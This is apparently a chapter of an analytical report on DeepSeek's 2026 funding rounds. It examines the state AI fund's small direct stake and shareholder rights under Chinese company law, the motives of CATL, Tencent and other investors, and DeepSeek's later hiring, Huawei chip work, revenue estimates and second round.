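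Officials have not published a list of the fund's investments. At a press conference on 19 October 2026, Wei Wei of the industry ministry said only that it had backed a number of good projects. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally based on company records and news reports, found about 16. The known sums came to some 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund. Among the investments were:

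- 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 percent of Kling AI, the video-generation business of Kuaishou
- 8.95 percent of Chaitin, a cybersecurity company
- 3.81 percent of the robot maker Deep Robotics
- 0.80 percent of iFlytek, a listed developer of speech and language models
- the lead role in a Moonshot round of more than $3.5 billion

Several of these companies were neither young nor small, so investing in DeepSeek fit the fund's usual practice. The Moonshot investment also shows that the fund could lead a large round. The fund had plenty of money left, so its small part in DeepSeek's round probably reflects what Liang offered or what the fund wanted.

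### The confusion with the Big Fund

According to TrendForce, the third phase of the Big Fund has 344 billion yuan in capital from 19 shareholders, including the Ministry of Finance and the largest state banks. It committed about 17 percent of that to the national AI fund. Nearly all the money the AI fund paid for its DeepSeek stake therefore came from the Big Fund. But the Big Fund is not a shareholder in DeepSeek and, as a limited partner, does not manage the AI fund's investments.

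Some coverage still confused the AI fund with the Big Fund after the round closed, though Jiang and Chen noted in June that the Big Fund had not led it. National Business Daily's *“不是你想投，梁文锋就会要你的钱”* correctly named the AI fund as the investor, but then cited a state-sector investor explaining why the "national Big Fund" held its shares directly.

The mistake misrepresents the size and purpose of the investment. The AI fund paid the least of the nine outside investors and did not lead the round. It needed no special reason to invest in DeepSeek, because language models are part of its mandate.

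### Can the fund sell before the others?

Reports differ on whether the five-year lock-up applies to the fund. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the fund was exempt. DoNews, which attributes its account only to foreign media, wrote that the lock-up covered all investors' shares.

Both accounts probably go back to the same report in The Information, so one of them is likely a misreading. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, which also summarizes that report, suggests how the misreading happened. It describes the partnership, then says all investors are subject to the lock-up, and then calls the fund the "sole exception" because it invested directly. The exception could be to the partnership alone or to the lock-up as well.

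Reuters is somewhat more likely to be right. Its reporters named the article they were summarising, and exempting the fund from the lock-up would fit the legal structure, since the simplest place for a lock-up is Chengli's partnership agreement, which the fund did not sign. But Liang could have asked the fund to agree to a lock-up separately, and no one has published the fund's contract.

The exemption may not be worth much. The fund is due to last until 2038, so a lock-up ending in 2031 would still leave it more than six years to sell. If it tried to sell to an outsider earlier, Article 84 of the Company Law would give DeepSeek's other shareholders 30 days to buy the stake on the same terms, and Liang could use that right to prevent a sale to an outsider. A stock market listing could also delay a sale. Under rules from 2021, anyone who becomes a shareholder in the year before a company applies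 to list in China must hold the new shares for 36 months. If DeepSeek applied before July 2027, the fund could not sell its first shares until July 2029, two years before the others' lock-up ends.

### What a 0.28 percent shareholder can do

DeepSeek is a limited liability company, and Chinese law gives even very small shareholders in such companies several rights. The article numbers below refer to the Company Law in force since July 2024.

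| Right | Article | Stake needed | Open to the fund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend and vote at shareholder meetings | 58, 65 | any | yes |
| Read and copy the articles, minutes, resolutions and financial reports | 57 | any | yes |
| Ask to inspect the accounting books | 57 | any | yes, for a proper purpose |
| Buy a proportional part of any new shares | 227 | any | yes, unless all shareholders agree otherwise |
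| Ask a court to cancel an improper resolution | 26 | any | yes, normally within 60 days |
| Sue on the company's behalf | 189 | any | yes |
| Demand that the company buy its shares | 89 | any | yes, in certain cases |
| Call for a special shareholder meeting | 62 | 10% of votes | no |
| Ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company | 231 | 10% of votes | no |
| Block changes to the articles or capital, or a merger | 66 | more than a third of votes | no |

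The fund's direct vote gives it almost no power, because Liang appears to control 99.7 percent of all votes. The fund would need about 120 times its first-round stake to block a major decision. Shareholders normally vote in proportion to their capital contributions, unless the company's articles set another rule. DeepSeek's articles are not public, so a special voting arrangement is possible, but none has been reported.

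The right to inspect the books could be more useful. The fund would have to state its purpose in writing. DeepSeek could refuse within 15 days if it had good reason to suspect an improper purpose, and the fund could then go to court. The right also covers accounting vouchers, such as the invoices behind each entry, and the books of wholly owned subsidiaries. With these records, the fund could check whether DeepSeek was paying High-Flyer too much for computing power.

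DeepSeek might object to an inspection because the fund also owns part of Moonshot, a competitor. The Supreme People's Court treats a shareholder that runs a competing business as having an improper purpose. Owning a minority stake is not the same as running the business, so the objection would probably fail unless the fund had passed information on.

If the books showed that a controlling shareholder had used related companies to harm DeepSeek, Article 22 would make that shareholder liable for the loss. The fund could ask DeepSeek's supervisor to sue a director who was responsible, and could sue in its own name if the supervisor refused or did not act within 30 days. But the damages would go to DeepSeek. If the fund recovered 1 billion yuan for the company, its 0.28 percent share of the benefit would be 2.8 million yuan. A purely financial investor would seldom quarrel with the founder over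 that amount, though a state institution might have other reasons to sue.

The fund bought more shares in the second round, in November. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, of which Chengyan took 3,438,974, according to 智东西. That leaves 32,237 yuan for the fund, or 0.16 percent of the enlarged company. At that round's price, those shares would cost about 0.98 billion yuan. This fits a report by The Information, which 智东西 relayed in October, that the fund had put in another billion. Its total stake is now about 0.39 percent.

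By law, a shareholder with 0.28 percent can claim 0.28 percent of a capital increase, so the fund was entitled to about 9,700 yuan of registered capital in November. It got more than three times that. Liang controlled the vote on the increase, so he must have been willing to let the fund have more.

The fund would lose some of these rights if DeepSeek went public, which 郑 reports it is preparing to do. DeepSeek would first have to become a joint-stock company, where shareholders normally must have held 3 percent of the shares for 180 days to inspect the accounting books, or 1 percent for the same period to sue on the company's behalf. The fund's stake would be below both thresholds. The fund could join with other shareholders to reach them, but the largest of those are Liang's own vehicles. A listed company must publish audited accounts and significant dealings with related parties, which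 would replace part of what the fund had lost.

### Why the fund holds its shares directly

The simplest explanation is that the fund's rules, or its managers' caution, required it to hold its votes directly. The investor quoted by National Business Daily said private firms can entrust their votes to a founder in return for some guarantees, but a state fund's decisions stand up better to a later audit if it exercises its rights independently. If DeepSeek lost most of its value, the managers of a fund that had given up its votes would have more to explain.

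战投观察 found the fund listed in the company register as an investor in ten companies, so it seems to normally hold shares in its own name. Some other state investors have a similar policy, including the one that 杨 reported had stayed out of the second round.

But no general rule requires state investors to hold direct voting shares. According to 证券时报, several of the largest state banks hold indirect stakes in DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund, another national state fund. In the second round, China Mobile and China Telecom accepted shares without votes. Any such requirement must therefore come from the particular institution. It explains why the AI fund would ask for direct shares better than why Liang agreed, since he could have turned the fund down, as he did other investors, and hardly needed its 0.98 billion yuan.

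He more likely agreed in order to gain political backing. The same state-sector investor said that the direct stake reflected the will of the state and could provide stability while China and the United States compete over AI. Having a national fund as a shareholder may reassure state-owned customers, banks and the local officials who have to approve a data centre. Refusing the fund could have offended the ministries behind it, while accepting it meant giving up less than a third of one percent of the votes.

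The investment received surprisingly little official publicity. The ministry did not name DeepSeek when it praised the fund's projects in October, and the public learned of the stake through leaks and the company register. The fund also backed Moonshot, so its stake does not show that DeepSeek is the government's chosen developer. The investment may have been meant mainly as a signal to officials and companies in China, who would hear of it without an announcement. Having a state shareholder could make it harder for DeepSeek to sell to cautious customers abroad.

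A third possibility is that the government wanted to monitor DeepSeek from the inside. The fund's rights to read shareholder minutes and inspect the books make this possible, and other outsiders do not have them. But these rights are better suited to protecting an investment than to controlling AI research. The minutes may be very short because one man casts nearly all the votes, and the accounts contain little information about what a new model can do. Overseeing the fund's own money was probably one purpose of the direct stake. There is no good evidence that the state used it to gain wider control.

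### Small state stakes in ByteDance and Alibaba

Since about 2020, Chinese state bodies have bought 1 percent stakes, often known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of several internet companies. These stakes carry special rights that have little to do with their size, so even a small one can matter a great deal.

| Company | State stake | Reported special rights |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's main unit in China (2021) | 1% | one of three board seats |
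| An Alibaba digital media unit (2023) | 1% | a board seat |
| Weibo's main unit in China (2020) | 1% | one of three board seats and some vetoes |
| DeepSeek (2026) | 0.28%, later about 0.39% | none |

Weibo's annual reports give the clearest description of such an arrangement. The state investor can appoint a director and veto certain content decisions and some future financings. A 1 percent shareholder has neither power under the Company Law, so Weibo had to grant them separately.

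The investors also differ. The stakes in all three internet companies involve the China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator founded with the finance ministry. The director appointed at ByteDance's unit, Wu Shugang, was an official at that regulator, whose duties include censorship. DeepSeek's state shareholder answers to the industry and finance ministries and paid the same price as private investors. Weibo's state shareholder paid only about 10.7 million yuan for its 1 percent, which suggests it invested more for influence than for a share of future profits.

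A direct state stake does not by itself imply a golden share. 战投观察 describes the China Internet Investment Fund as a broad technology investor and counts 100 companies in its portfolio, 36 of them listed.

No report mentions a DeepSeek board seat or veto for the AI fund. The evidence that the fund has no seat is stronger than the evidence that it has no veto. The company register publishes directors' names, and journalists who studied changes to the register in July and November reported new shareholders but no new director. In early 2025 DeepSeek apparently had no board to join. A veto could be in the articles or in a private agreement, where outsiders would not see it. If one exists, DeepSeek may have to disclose it when it applies for a stock market listing.

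### State influence without shares

The Chinese government had considerable power over DeepSeek before it owned any part of the company, and that power does not depend on shareholder votes. Since August 2023, developers offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on what the chatbots may generate. Developers whose chatbots could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, which can order changes or suspend a service. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to assist state intelligence work.

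Officials can also influence who works for DeepSeek and who invests in it. In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees could not travel abroad freely and that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, was screening potential investors. In May 2026 Lazarus reported that the central government had ordered several other AI companies not to take American capital without permission, a restriction that a 0.28 percent shareholder could not impose.

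The government's most direct pressure on DeepSeek concerns chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but that the attempt ran into technical problems. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had given DeepSeek conditional approval to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip that American rules had only recently allowed into China. DeepSeek therefore needs permission from both governments for its most important purchases. Liang was still counting mainly on Nvidia machines in May, so Beijing could disrupt his plans far more by reversing its approval than by using the fund's vote.

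## Why CATL and Tencent bought shares without votes

CATL, a battery maker, became DeepSeek's second-largest outside investor despite never having invested in a developer of large language models. Most explanations concern electricity. DeepSeek wants to build data centres, which use a great deal of power, and CATL sells batteries that can store it. This gives CATL a good reason to seek ties with DeepSeek, but battery sales alone would probably earn too little to justify a 5 billion yuan investment.

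### CATL's money

CATL, short for Contemporary Amperex Technology, is based in the south-eastern city of Ningde and chaired by Zeng Yuqun. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of 276.9 billion yuan and a net profit of 43.3 billion (Colthorpe, 2026, *Energy storage generates nearly 20% of CATL’s revenues in first half*). Batteries for electric vehicles brought in 69 percent of the revenue. Another 19 percent came from storage systems, which hold electricity for power grids, factories and other large users. Storage revenue grew by about 88 percent in a year, nearly twice as fast as revenue from vehicle batteries, and storage had a higher profit margin.

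CATL's 5 billion yuan investment in DeepSeek equals about three weeks of its profit. The company had nearly 392.5 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to its record of its March 2026 results call, so the stake cost little more than 1 percent of that. In July CATL announced that it would spend up to 40 billion yuan buying back its own shares. It could afford to invest in DeepSeek on a fairly small chance of a large benefit.

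Some of the 5 billion yuan may have come from investors other than CATL. Judging by the stakes in Chengli, CATL's subsidiary Wending Investment paid about 3.5 billion. Puquan Capital supplied the other 1.5 billion, some of which may belong to other investors in its funds. Together, Wending and Puquan have a right to the gains on about 1.4 percent of DeepSeek.

### What batteries do in a data centre

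An AI data centre runs day and night, but its power use is uneven. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so the load can drop and jump back within a second. At a site that draws 1 gigawatt, a 30 percent swing would be 300 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. Once a model is in use, the load also varies over the day with the number of users.

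The oldest use of batteries in data centres is backup. If the grid fails, they keep the servers running for the few minutes that diesel generators need to start. Batteries can also smooth the rapid swings by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they resume. This takes high-rate cells, which can release their energy unusually fast. Zeng told an industry conference on 15 October that CATL's high-rate cells and control software could respond to an AI data centre's changing load within milliseconds, according to 证券时报.

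Backup and smoothing need a lot of power but only briefly, so the batteries can be fairly small. Storing wind and solar power takes much larger ones, because they have to supply the site for hours. These larger batteries can also save money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. CATL helped build such a system for the AI company SenseTime at its data centre in Lingang, Shanghai. It holds 35.8 megawatt-hours and can deliver 17.9 megawatts, enough for two hours at full power.

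Hours of storage would be most useful in a place like Ulanqab, the Inner Mongolian city where DeepSeek advertised data-centre jobs. The region has plenty of wind and sun, but a data centre can't stop when the wind drops. China has also set a target for new data centres in its national computing hubs to get more than 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources. Inner Mongolia has one of these hubs, though the target may not cover every site there. Operators can also buy renewable power through the grid, so the target alone doesn't force them to install batteries.

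### A battery for a 1-gigawatt site

If DeepSeek builds a site that draws a steady 1 gigawatt and wants enough storage to run it for four hours, CATL could sell it 4 gigawatt-hours of batteries (1 gigawatt × 4 hours, or 4 million kilowatt-hours).

CATL's results suggest a rough price. It earned 53.3 billion yuan from storage in the first half of 2026 and shipped about 58 gigawatt-hours of storage batteries in the second quarter, according to Dolphin Research's *CATL riding high, but is it just 'hot air'?* (2026). If it had shipped as much in the first quarter, the average price would have been about 460 yuan per kilowatt-hour. It probably shipped less, which would make the price higher, so 500 yuan is a reasonable assumption. That average covers complete systems and separate cells sold in China and abroad.

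| Use at a 1-gigawatt site | Assumption | Energy stored | Cost at 500 yuan per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing swings of 300 megawatts | cells that can discharge fully in 6 minutes | 30 megawatt-hours | 15 million yuan |
| Backup until generators start | 10 minutes | 167 megawatt-hours | 83 million yuan |
| Running the whole site on batteries | 4 hours | 4 gigawatt-hours | 2 billion yuan |
| 80 percent solar power, with no wind power | 8 hours of sun a day | 11.2 gigawatt-hours | 5.6 billion yuan |

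The solar case is extreme. The site uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, and 80 percent of that is 19.2. It can use 8 gigawatt-hours directly from the panels during eight hours of sun, so the batteries have to supply the other 11.2. Wind power at night would reduce that considerably. In practice, all four batteries would have to be somewhat larger, because some energy is lost in charging and discharging.

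The four-hour battery would cost 2 billion yuan, two fifths of the 5 billion the CATL group paid for its DeepSeek shares. At CATL's 24 percent gross margin on storage, the order would bring in about 480 million yuan of gross profit, before research, administration and tax. CATL would need more than ten such orders to earn back the 5 billion, but battery sales don't have to cover the whole sum because the group still owns the shares.

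DeepSeek is also a long way from using a gigawatt. In May, Liang compared its computing power to that of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, those would draw 30 megawatts, and a four-hour battery for them would cost about 60 million yuan. He thought a much larger model would need 50,000 GB300 chips, which might draw a little over 100 megawatts. With Huawei's chips he would need 200,000, which would draw about 300 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each. So a shortage of Nvidia chips could make electricity, and therefore batteries, more important to DeepSeek.

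A June column on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, *腾讯算生态、宁德算电表*, gave a larger estimate of 15 to 20 gigawatt-hours for the storage needs of a very large data centre, but named no source. That much storage would run a 1-gigawatt site for 15 to 20 hours, so the figure is plausible only for a site that gets little power from the grid, or one much larger than a gigawatt. 财新网's *宁德时代拓展新业务 5个月内入股三家AIDC相关公司* (2026) describes CATL's recent AI investments as preparation for a market that has not yet taken off, and forecasts that AI data centres will need only limited storage in the near term.

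Outside China, at least one AI developer already uses batteries on this scale. 虎嗅网 cites a count from satellite images of about 720 Tesla Megapack batteries at the data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's company. At about 3.9 megawatt-hours each, they would hold 2.8 gigawatt-hours. But Musk runs both Tesla and xAI, whereas CATL has no similar control over DeepSeek's purchases.

### Has CATL sold DeepSeek anything?

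Outsiders have linked CATL's investment to batteries, but neither company is known to have done so. An executive in Hangzhou's computing industry told National Business Daily that DeepSeek very probably had its future need for solar power and storage in mind when it let CATL invest. The 钛媒体 column went further and treated DeepSeek's expansion plans as future orders for CATL. No supply contract or joint project between the two companies has come to light.

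钛媒体's *宁德时代投资 DeepSeek，是曾毓群的一场 AI 阳谋* quotes an interview in which Zeng said that CATL treats AI as a tool and doesn't intend to compete with AI companies, but that AI runs on energy and CATL hoped to contribute to energy systems for AI data centres. He had already spoken in November 2024 of building independent power systems for very large data centres or whole cities. CATL's notes from a July 2026 investor meeting listed AI data centres among the areas it was developing, according to EnergyTrend (2026).

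CATL and a related fund made two other investments in the spring of 2026 that fit this plan more closely:

- In April CATL agreed to pay about 4.1 billion yuan for 49 percent of the company that controls Zhongheng Electric. Zhongheng makes high-voltage direct-current equipment, which supplies servers with fewer wasteful conversions between alternating and direct current. It had about 31 percent of the Chinese market for such equipment in AI data centres in 2025, and its customers include Alibaba and Tencent.
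- In May a CATL-related fund agreed to buy 38.1 percent of VNET, which runs more than 50 data centres, for about $942 million (6.4 billion yuan).

CATL itself spent less than the roughly 15.5 billion yuan that articles about its move into AI often reach by adding these sums to the 5 billion for DeepSeek. The fund that bought the VNET shares is not part of CATL's consolidated accounts, as the Huatai Securities analyst 杨 (2026) noted, and Puquan may have used other people's money for its part of the DeepSeek stake. Only the Zhongheng investment and Wending's part of the DeepSeek stake, about 7.6 billion yuan together, clearly came from CATL.

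The business purpose of both other deals was explicit. CATL and Zhongheng signed a cooperation agreement that covers computing infrastructure, and CATL and VNET proposed to build gigawatt-scale sites that combine computing and power supply. CATL's reticence is therefore probably not the only reason that no such agreement with DeepSeek has been announced. Anthropic likewise committed to using computing power based on Nvidia's chips after Nvidia and Microsoft invested $15 billion in it, according to 凤凰网's *宁王的资本局，神似英伟达* (2026). If DeepSeek has promised CATL anything similar, neither company has announced it.

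CATL wasn't short of customers either. Its battery factories ran at almost 95 percent of capacity in the first half of 2026. To fill large new orders, it would have had to expand the factories or build up stock, and it was already doing both.

Still, a supplier can benefit from learning a customer's plans early. CATL has bought stakes in several carmakers, which 凤凰网 thinks let it see their plans while they were still designing new cars and choosing parts. Data centre designers similarly have to plan batteries together with power lines and electrical equipment. If DeepSeek builds a data centre at Ulanqab, CATL may hear about it sooner than other battery makers and have a better chance of making an offer, though the shares don't oblige Liang to accept it.

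CATL seems comfortable without control. Zhongheng's founder kept control of the company, and VNET's founder still has the most votes there. At DeepSeek, votes on 1.4 percent of the shares could not have overridden Liang's majority, and CATL could hardly have insisted on them. 虎嗅网 reported that one investor who wanted to put in 3 billion yuan approached a High-Flyer executive through personal contacts and got only an email address for submitting documents. That investor did not get into the round.

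### Other reasons for CATL to invest

CATL may have expected DeepSeek's shares to rise. Yicai reported that the second round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, which made the CATL group's first stake worth roughly 7.2 billion in November. That is a paper gain of 2.2 billion yuan in five months, more than four times the gross profit on the four-hour battery. CATL can't sell until the lock-up ends, and the price could fall before then. But its investment vehicles put in about 10 billion yuan more in the second round, which suggests that they expected further gains.

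CATL's investments brought in 6.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 11 percent of its profit before tax, according to 凤凰网. Of that, 5.72 billion came from joint ventures and associates, companies in which CATL has enough influence to count a share of their profits as its own. DeepSeek, by contrast, makes losses and gives CATL no influence, so any return will have to come from a higher share price.

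虎嗅网 argues instead that CATL needed an AI story to tell its own shareholders. CATL's net profit rose only 14.5 percent in the third quarter, while revenue rose 58.6 percent, according to Morningstar's *CATL's Quarterly Profit Rose, But Margins Remain Under Pressure* (2026). The results disappointed investors, and its mainland shares fell 12 percent the next trading day, to about half their May peak. A place among DeepSeek's few chosen investors might reassure CATL's shareholders.

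The dates fit the second round much better than the first. In June CATL had just reported that quarterly profit had grown by 48.5 percent, and the bad results came four months later. 虎嗅网's comparison with the computer maker Lenovo is also weak. Lenovo's market value roughly quadrupled in 2026, but by then more than a third of its revenue was related to AI, whereas a stake in DeepSeek adds nothing to CATL's revenue.

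CATL could also use DeepSeek's models to search for battery materials or control its factories, but DeepSeek publishes its models, so CATL can run them without owning shares. It would need a stake only if it wanted help from DeepSeek's engineers, whom Liang prefers to keep on research. CATL spent 11.4 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2026, so even a small improvement from using the models would be worth a lot. In October it set up a storage company with registered capital of 5 billion yuan, and its registered activities include developing AI software, 东方财富网 reported. But Chinese companies often register for far more activities than they carry out, and this list also includes quantum computing.

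CATL may also have invested to improve its political standing, though there is no direct evidence of this. It joined the national AI fund in backing a company that the government considers important, which may help CATL when it needs officials' approval for mines or power projects. The connection could also do CATL some harm abroad, where it makes 31 percent of its sales at higher margins than in China, and where several governments have barred DeepSeek from official devices. CATL had less to lose in the United States because the Defense Department had already put it on a list of companies that the department links to the Chinese military, a description CATL rejects.

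CATL most likely bought the shares because it hoped to make money and get to know a future customer. Few other investments offered both, and CATL could afford to lose the money.

### Tencent's own models and DeepSeek's

Tencent's investment needs less explaining because AI is central to its business, but its own Hunyuan models compete with DeepSeek's and are not obviously weak. In early May 2026, the latest one, Hy3 preview, was the most used model of the week on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed 3.66 trillion tokens, though the 钛媒体 column on Tencent and CATL attributes some of this usage to promotions.

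Tencent was doing much worse with the public. The same column cites figures from the research firm QuestMobile for monthly users of the main chatbots in March 2026:

| Chatbot | Owner | Monthly users, March 2026 | New users in the first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 345 million | about 100 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 166 million | about 126 million |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 57 million | 8.2 million |

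Yuanbao had reportedly passed 100 million users around the Chinese New Year, so either many of them soon left or the counts use different methods. Tencent was behind by either count. It also owns WeChat, a messaging app that would give a good model an audience of more than a billion people.

Tencent was already using DeepSeek's technology. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1 came out, it added the model to its Yuanbao chatbot and began testing it in WeChat's search function. (DoNews incorrectly dates this to early 2026.) Its cloud business also began offering DeepSeek's models to companies that month. Tencent later reported that Yuanbao's daily users increased twentyfold between February and March 2025.

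Tencent did all this without owning any of DeepSeek, and the investment gave it no exclusive rights to the models, which Alibaba's cloud business can also offer. Tencent may have bought some protection in case Liang stops publishing his best models. It would then need a commercial agreement with him, and an existing investor might get better terms. But nothing suggests that Liang promised Tencent access.

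The shares also give Tencent some compensation if DeepSeek outdoes Hunyuan. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for its first-round stake, which covers about 2.8 percent of DeepSeek. If DeepSeek became ten times as valuable as it was in June, the stake would be worth about 100 billion yuan before dilution by later rounds. That return would be large, but small compared with what Tencent could lose if another company's AI assistant replaced WeChat as the place where people shop, search and book. Tencent spent 37 billion yuan on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, mainly for AI, so the stake cost about as much as 24 days of that spending. It was a cheap addition to Tencent's own programme and doesn't suggest that the company was giving up on Hunyuan.

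Rivalry with Alibaba and ByteDance probably made the investment more attractive to Tencent. Both were ahead of Tencent in chatbots and were starting to make money from them. ByteDance introduced Doubao subscriptions on 4 May at 68, 200 and 500 yuan. A close partnership between DeepSeek and either company would have left Tencent further behind. As a shareholder without votes, however, Tencent can't prevent such a partnership or stop Liang from later selling shares to Alibaba.

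Tencent's cloud business might gain a customer, since DeepSeek reportedly still rents much of its computing power. But no large contract between them is known, and DeepSeek is trying to build more of its own data centres. According to DoNews, Tencent could also help DeepSeek reach the public. That would be valuable to most AI companies, but Liang has shown little interest in competing for chatbot users.

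Liang's terms also forbade investors to recruit any more of his staff. Tencent had previously hired Wang Bingxuan from DeepSeek, but it evidently valued a small stake more than the chance to recruit a few more researchers.

Tencent often invests this way. It had previously bought minority stakes in Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, three of DeepSeek's main Chinese competitors, while continuing to develop its own models. Because it owns shares in several competing companies, it doesn't have to guess which will succeed, and a vote at DeepSeek would have been of little use for that.

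### JD.com and NetEase

JD.com and NetEase each paid about 3 billion yuan for a right to the gains on roughly 0.85 percent of DeepSeek. Neither has explained why. A June column on 凤凰网 suggested that the industrial investors could bring DeepSeek business customers and practical uses for its models, JD.com in retail and NetEase in games. Both companies could certainly use a strong model, JD.com for customer service and product search, and NetEase for game characters that talk with players. They are also weaker in AI than Tencent, so they depend more on other companies' models. But they too can download DeepSeek's models for free, so the shares make most sense as a financial investment that might also bring them closer to DeepSeek's engineers. NetEase bought more in the second round. Yicai's account of that round doesn't mention JD.com, but it doesn't name every investor.

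## July to December 2026: spending, a second round and plans to list shares

On 25 June, ten days after the first round closed, DeepSeek wrote in a job notice that it was trying to at least double the size of every department, DoNews reported. By mid-July it was raising money again and preparing to list its shares. DeepSeek has published no accounts for these months, so outsiders have to infer its spending from job notices, other companies' share sales and the software it released.

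### Hiring and small investments

On 7 September DeepSeek's Harness team advertised 150 jobs. A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks as an agent. 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) reported that the company had about 300 employees, so filling these jobs would increase its staff by about half.

The timing of the hiring suggests a link with the first round, but DeepSeek hardly needed the money for salaries. If each of the 150 new employees cost 2 million yuan a year, the annual total would be 300 million, or 0.6 percent of the 51 billion yuan raised. The round probably helped more by putting a price on the options DeepSeek could offer them.

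DeepSeek also began buying shares in other companies. It put about 175 million yuan into the listing of the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026). In August it spent another 141 million yuan on shares in the robot maker Unitree. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said the two companies had agreed to work together on AGI research, robots and large models. In October 证券时报 reported that DeepSeek also planned to invest in Winverse AI, a company a few months old that was developing models to control robots. Its founder, Hu Han, previously led work at Tencent on models that handle images as well as text. The deal would value Winverse at about $400 million.

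The CXMT and Unitree purchases together equal almost a third of DeepSeek's total costs in 2025. They would have been a strange use of the old budget, so the round very likely made them easier, although DeepSeek bought through a fund whose source of money is unknown. The purchases only loosely fit Liang's statement to investors in May that he had no interest in anything that did not make models more intelligent. He may think models need experience of the physical world. 证券时报 reported that he was meeting founders of robotics companies and considering a robotics team of his own.

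### Computing power and Huawei

People familiar with the plans told Fan and Li in July that DeepSeek wanted more money partly to increase its computing capacity. DeepSeek has not said how many chips it has bought since June or how much progress it has made on its data centres. The advertisements for data-centre staff in Inner Mongolia appeared before the first round closed, so that project had already begun, though money from the round may be paying for it.

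DeepSeek's progress with Huawei is better documented. On 30 September DeepSeek published open-source programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, including libraries for calculation and for communication between chips, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). The two companies had also developed a way to run 128 Ascend 950 chips as a "supernode", a group connected closely enough to work almost like one computer. DeepSeek recommended writing the code in TileLang, which it described as simpler than Nvidia's CUDA.

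In April DeepSeek had published its fast program for V4's experts only for CUDA, so this release gave developers using Ascend chips much more to work with. The release does not show that DeepSeek can train its largest models on Ascend chips. Liang thought a much larger model would need 200,000 Huawei chips, about 1,560 times as many as the supernode has. Huawei did not expect customers to use its new systems widely for training until 2027.

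The first round probably had little to do with this work. Liang already expected TileLang to solve many of the software problems when he spoke to investors in May, and Huawei's engineers helped develop the tools. If Huawei can make large numbers of chips, money will matter more when DeepSeek orders them.

### Models, prices and revenue

DeepSeek released V4 as a preview in April, before it had received any outside money. It updated its model in October and released a new agent architecture at the end of that month, according to headlines in Yicai's weekly news summaries. Chips bought over the summer could have helped with the October update, but most of the research behind it was probably done before the round.

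DeepSeek appears to have kept its policy of publishing its work after taking on outside investors. The Ascend tools are open source, and nothing reported since June suggests that DeepSeek has stopped releasing its models.

DeepSeek cut prices during the funding talks in the spring but raised them in late summer, according to Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of unlisted companies. Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a year) was $450 million in July, $500 million in August and $1 billion in September.

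These estimates imply very sudden growth. Annualised revenue of $450 million means sales of $37.5 million in July, more than half of the $70.7 million that DeepSeek reportedly earned in the first seven months of the year. That is possible if most customers arrived in early summer, but Sacra may have extrapolated from an unusually good week.

The jump from August to September fits Liang's prediction in May that doubling the price would nearly double revenue, though part of it could also have come from new customers.

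If sales continue at $1 billion a year, or 6.7 billion yuan, they would cover DeepSeek's old budget. At the gross margin of 82.9 percent reported for the first seven months, they would leave about 5.6 billion yuan a year for research and other costs. DeepSeek's total costs in those months came to about 2 billion yuan at a yearly rate. Higher prices would thus do more than the first round to make the company self-supporting, unless it greatly expands its research, which is what it raised the money to do.

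### The second round

Reports of the second round in July differed widely on how much DeepSeek wanted to raise. Fan and Li's sources said it wanted at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion. People involved in the deal told the magazine Caijing that it wanted 50 billion at a valuation of about 500 billion, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). Both reports could be right, since 10 billion was only a minimum.

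After the transcript of Liang's May meeting leaked, DeepSeek told some of the investors that it was suspending the deal. Caijing's sources said that DeepSeek soon restarted the round and expected to sign agreements in late August. In early September it was still reportedly raising 50 billion yuan, but by 13 October the planned amount had doubled. On 30 October Chinese media reported a final total of 105.5 billion yuan.

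DeepSeek still has not announced how much it raised. In November, 郑 reported that the company register listed a new shareholder, a partnership called Chengyan, with 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. 杨 listed the 31 investors who had joined the partnership. The payments in the table are calculated, as explained below.

| Investor | Share of Chengyan | Implied payment, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.57% | 10 |
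| CATL group (three funds) | 9.57% | 10 |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8 |
| Monolith | 7.17% | 7.5 |
| A fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78% | 5 |
| CPE Yuanfeng, Boyu, Loyal Valley, Shixiang and Shixi Capital | about 3.35% each | 3.5 each |
| IDG Capital | 3.32% | 3.5 |
| China Telecom, vivo, Midea, Meituan's investment arm, Gaorong and Legend Capital | 2.87% each | 3 each |
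| Luxshare | 2.77% | 2.9 |
| NetEase | 2.39% | 2.5 |
| Nine others | 0.48–1.60% each | 0.5–1.7 each |

The nine others include the social network Xiaohongshu, the carmaker Geely and a company linked to the travel agency Ctrip. JD.com is the only outside investor from the first round that does not appear to have joined the second. Alibaba and ByteDance are not among the investors in either round.

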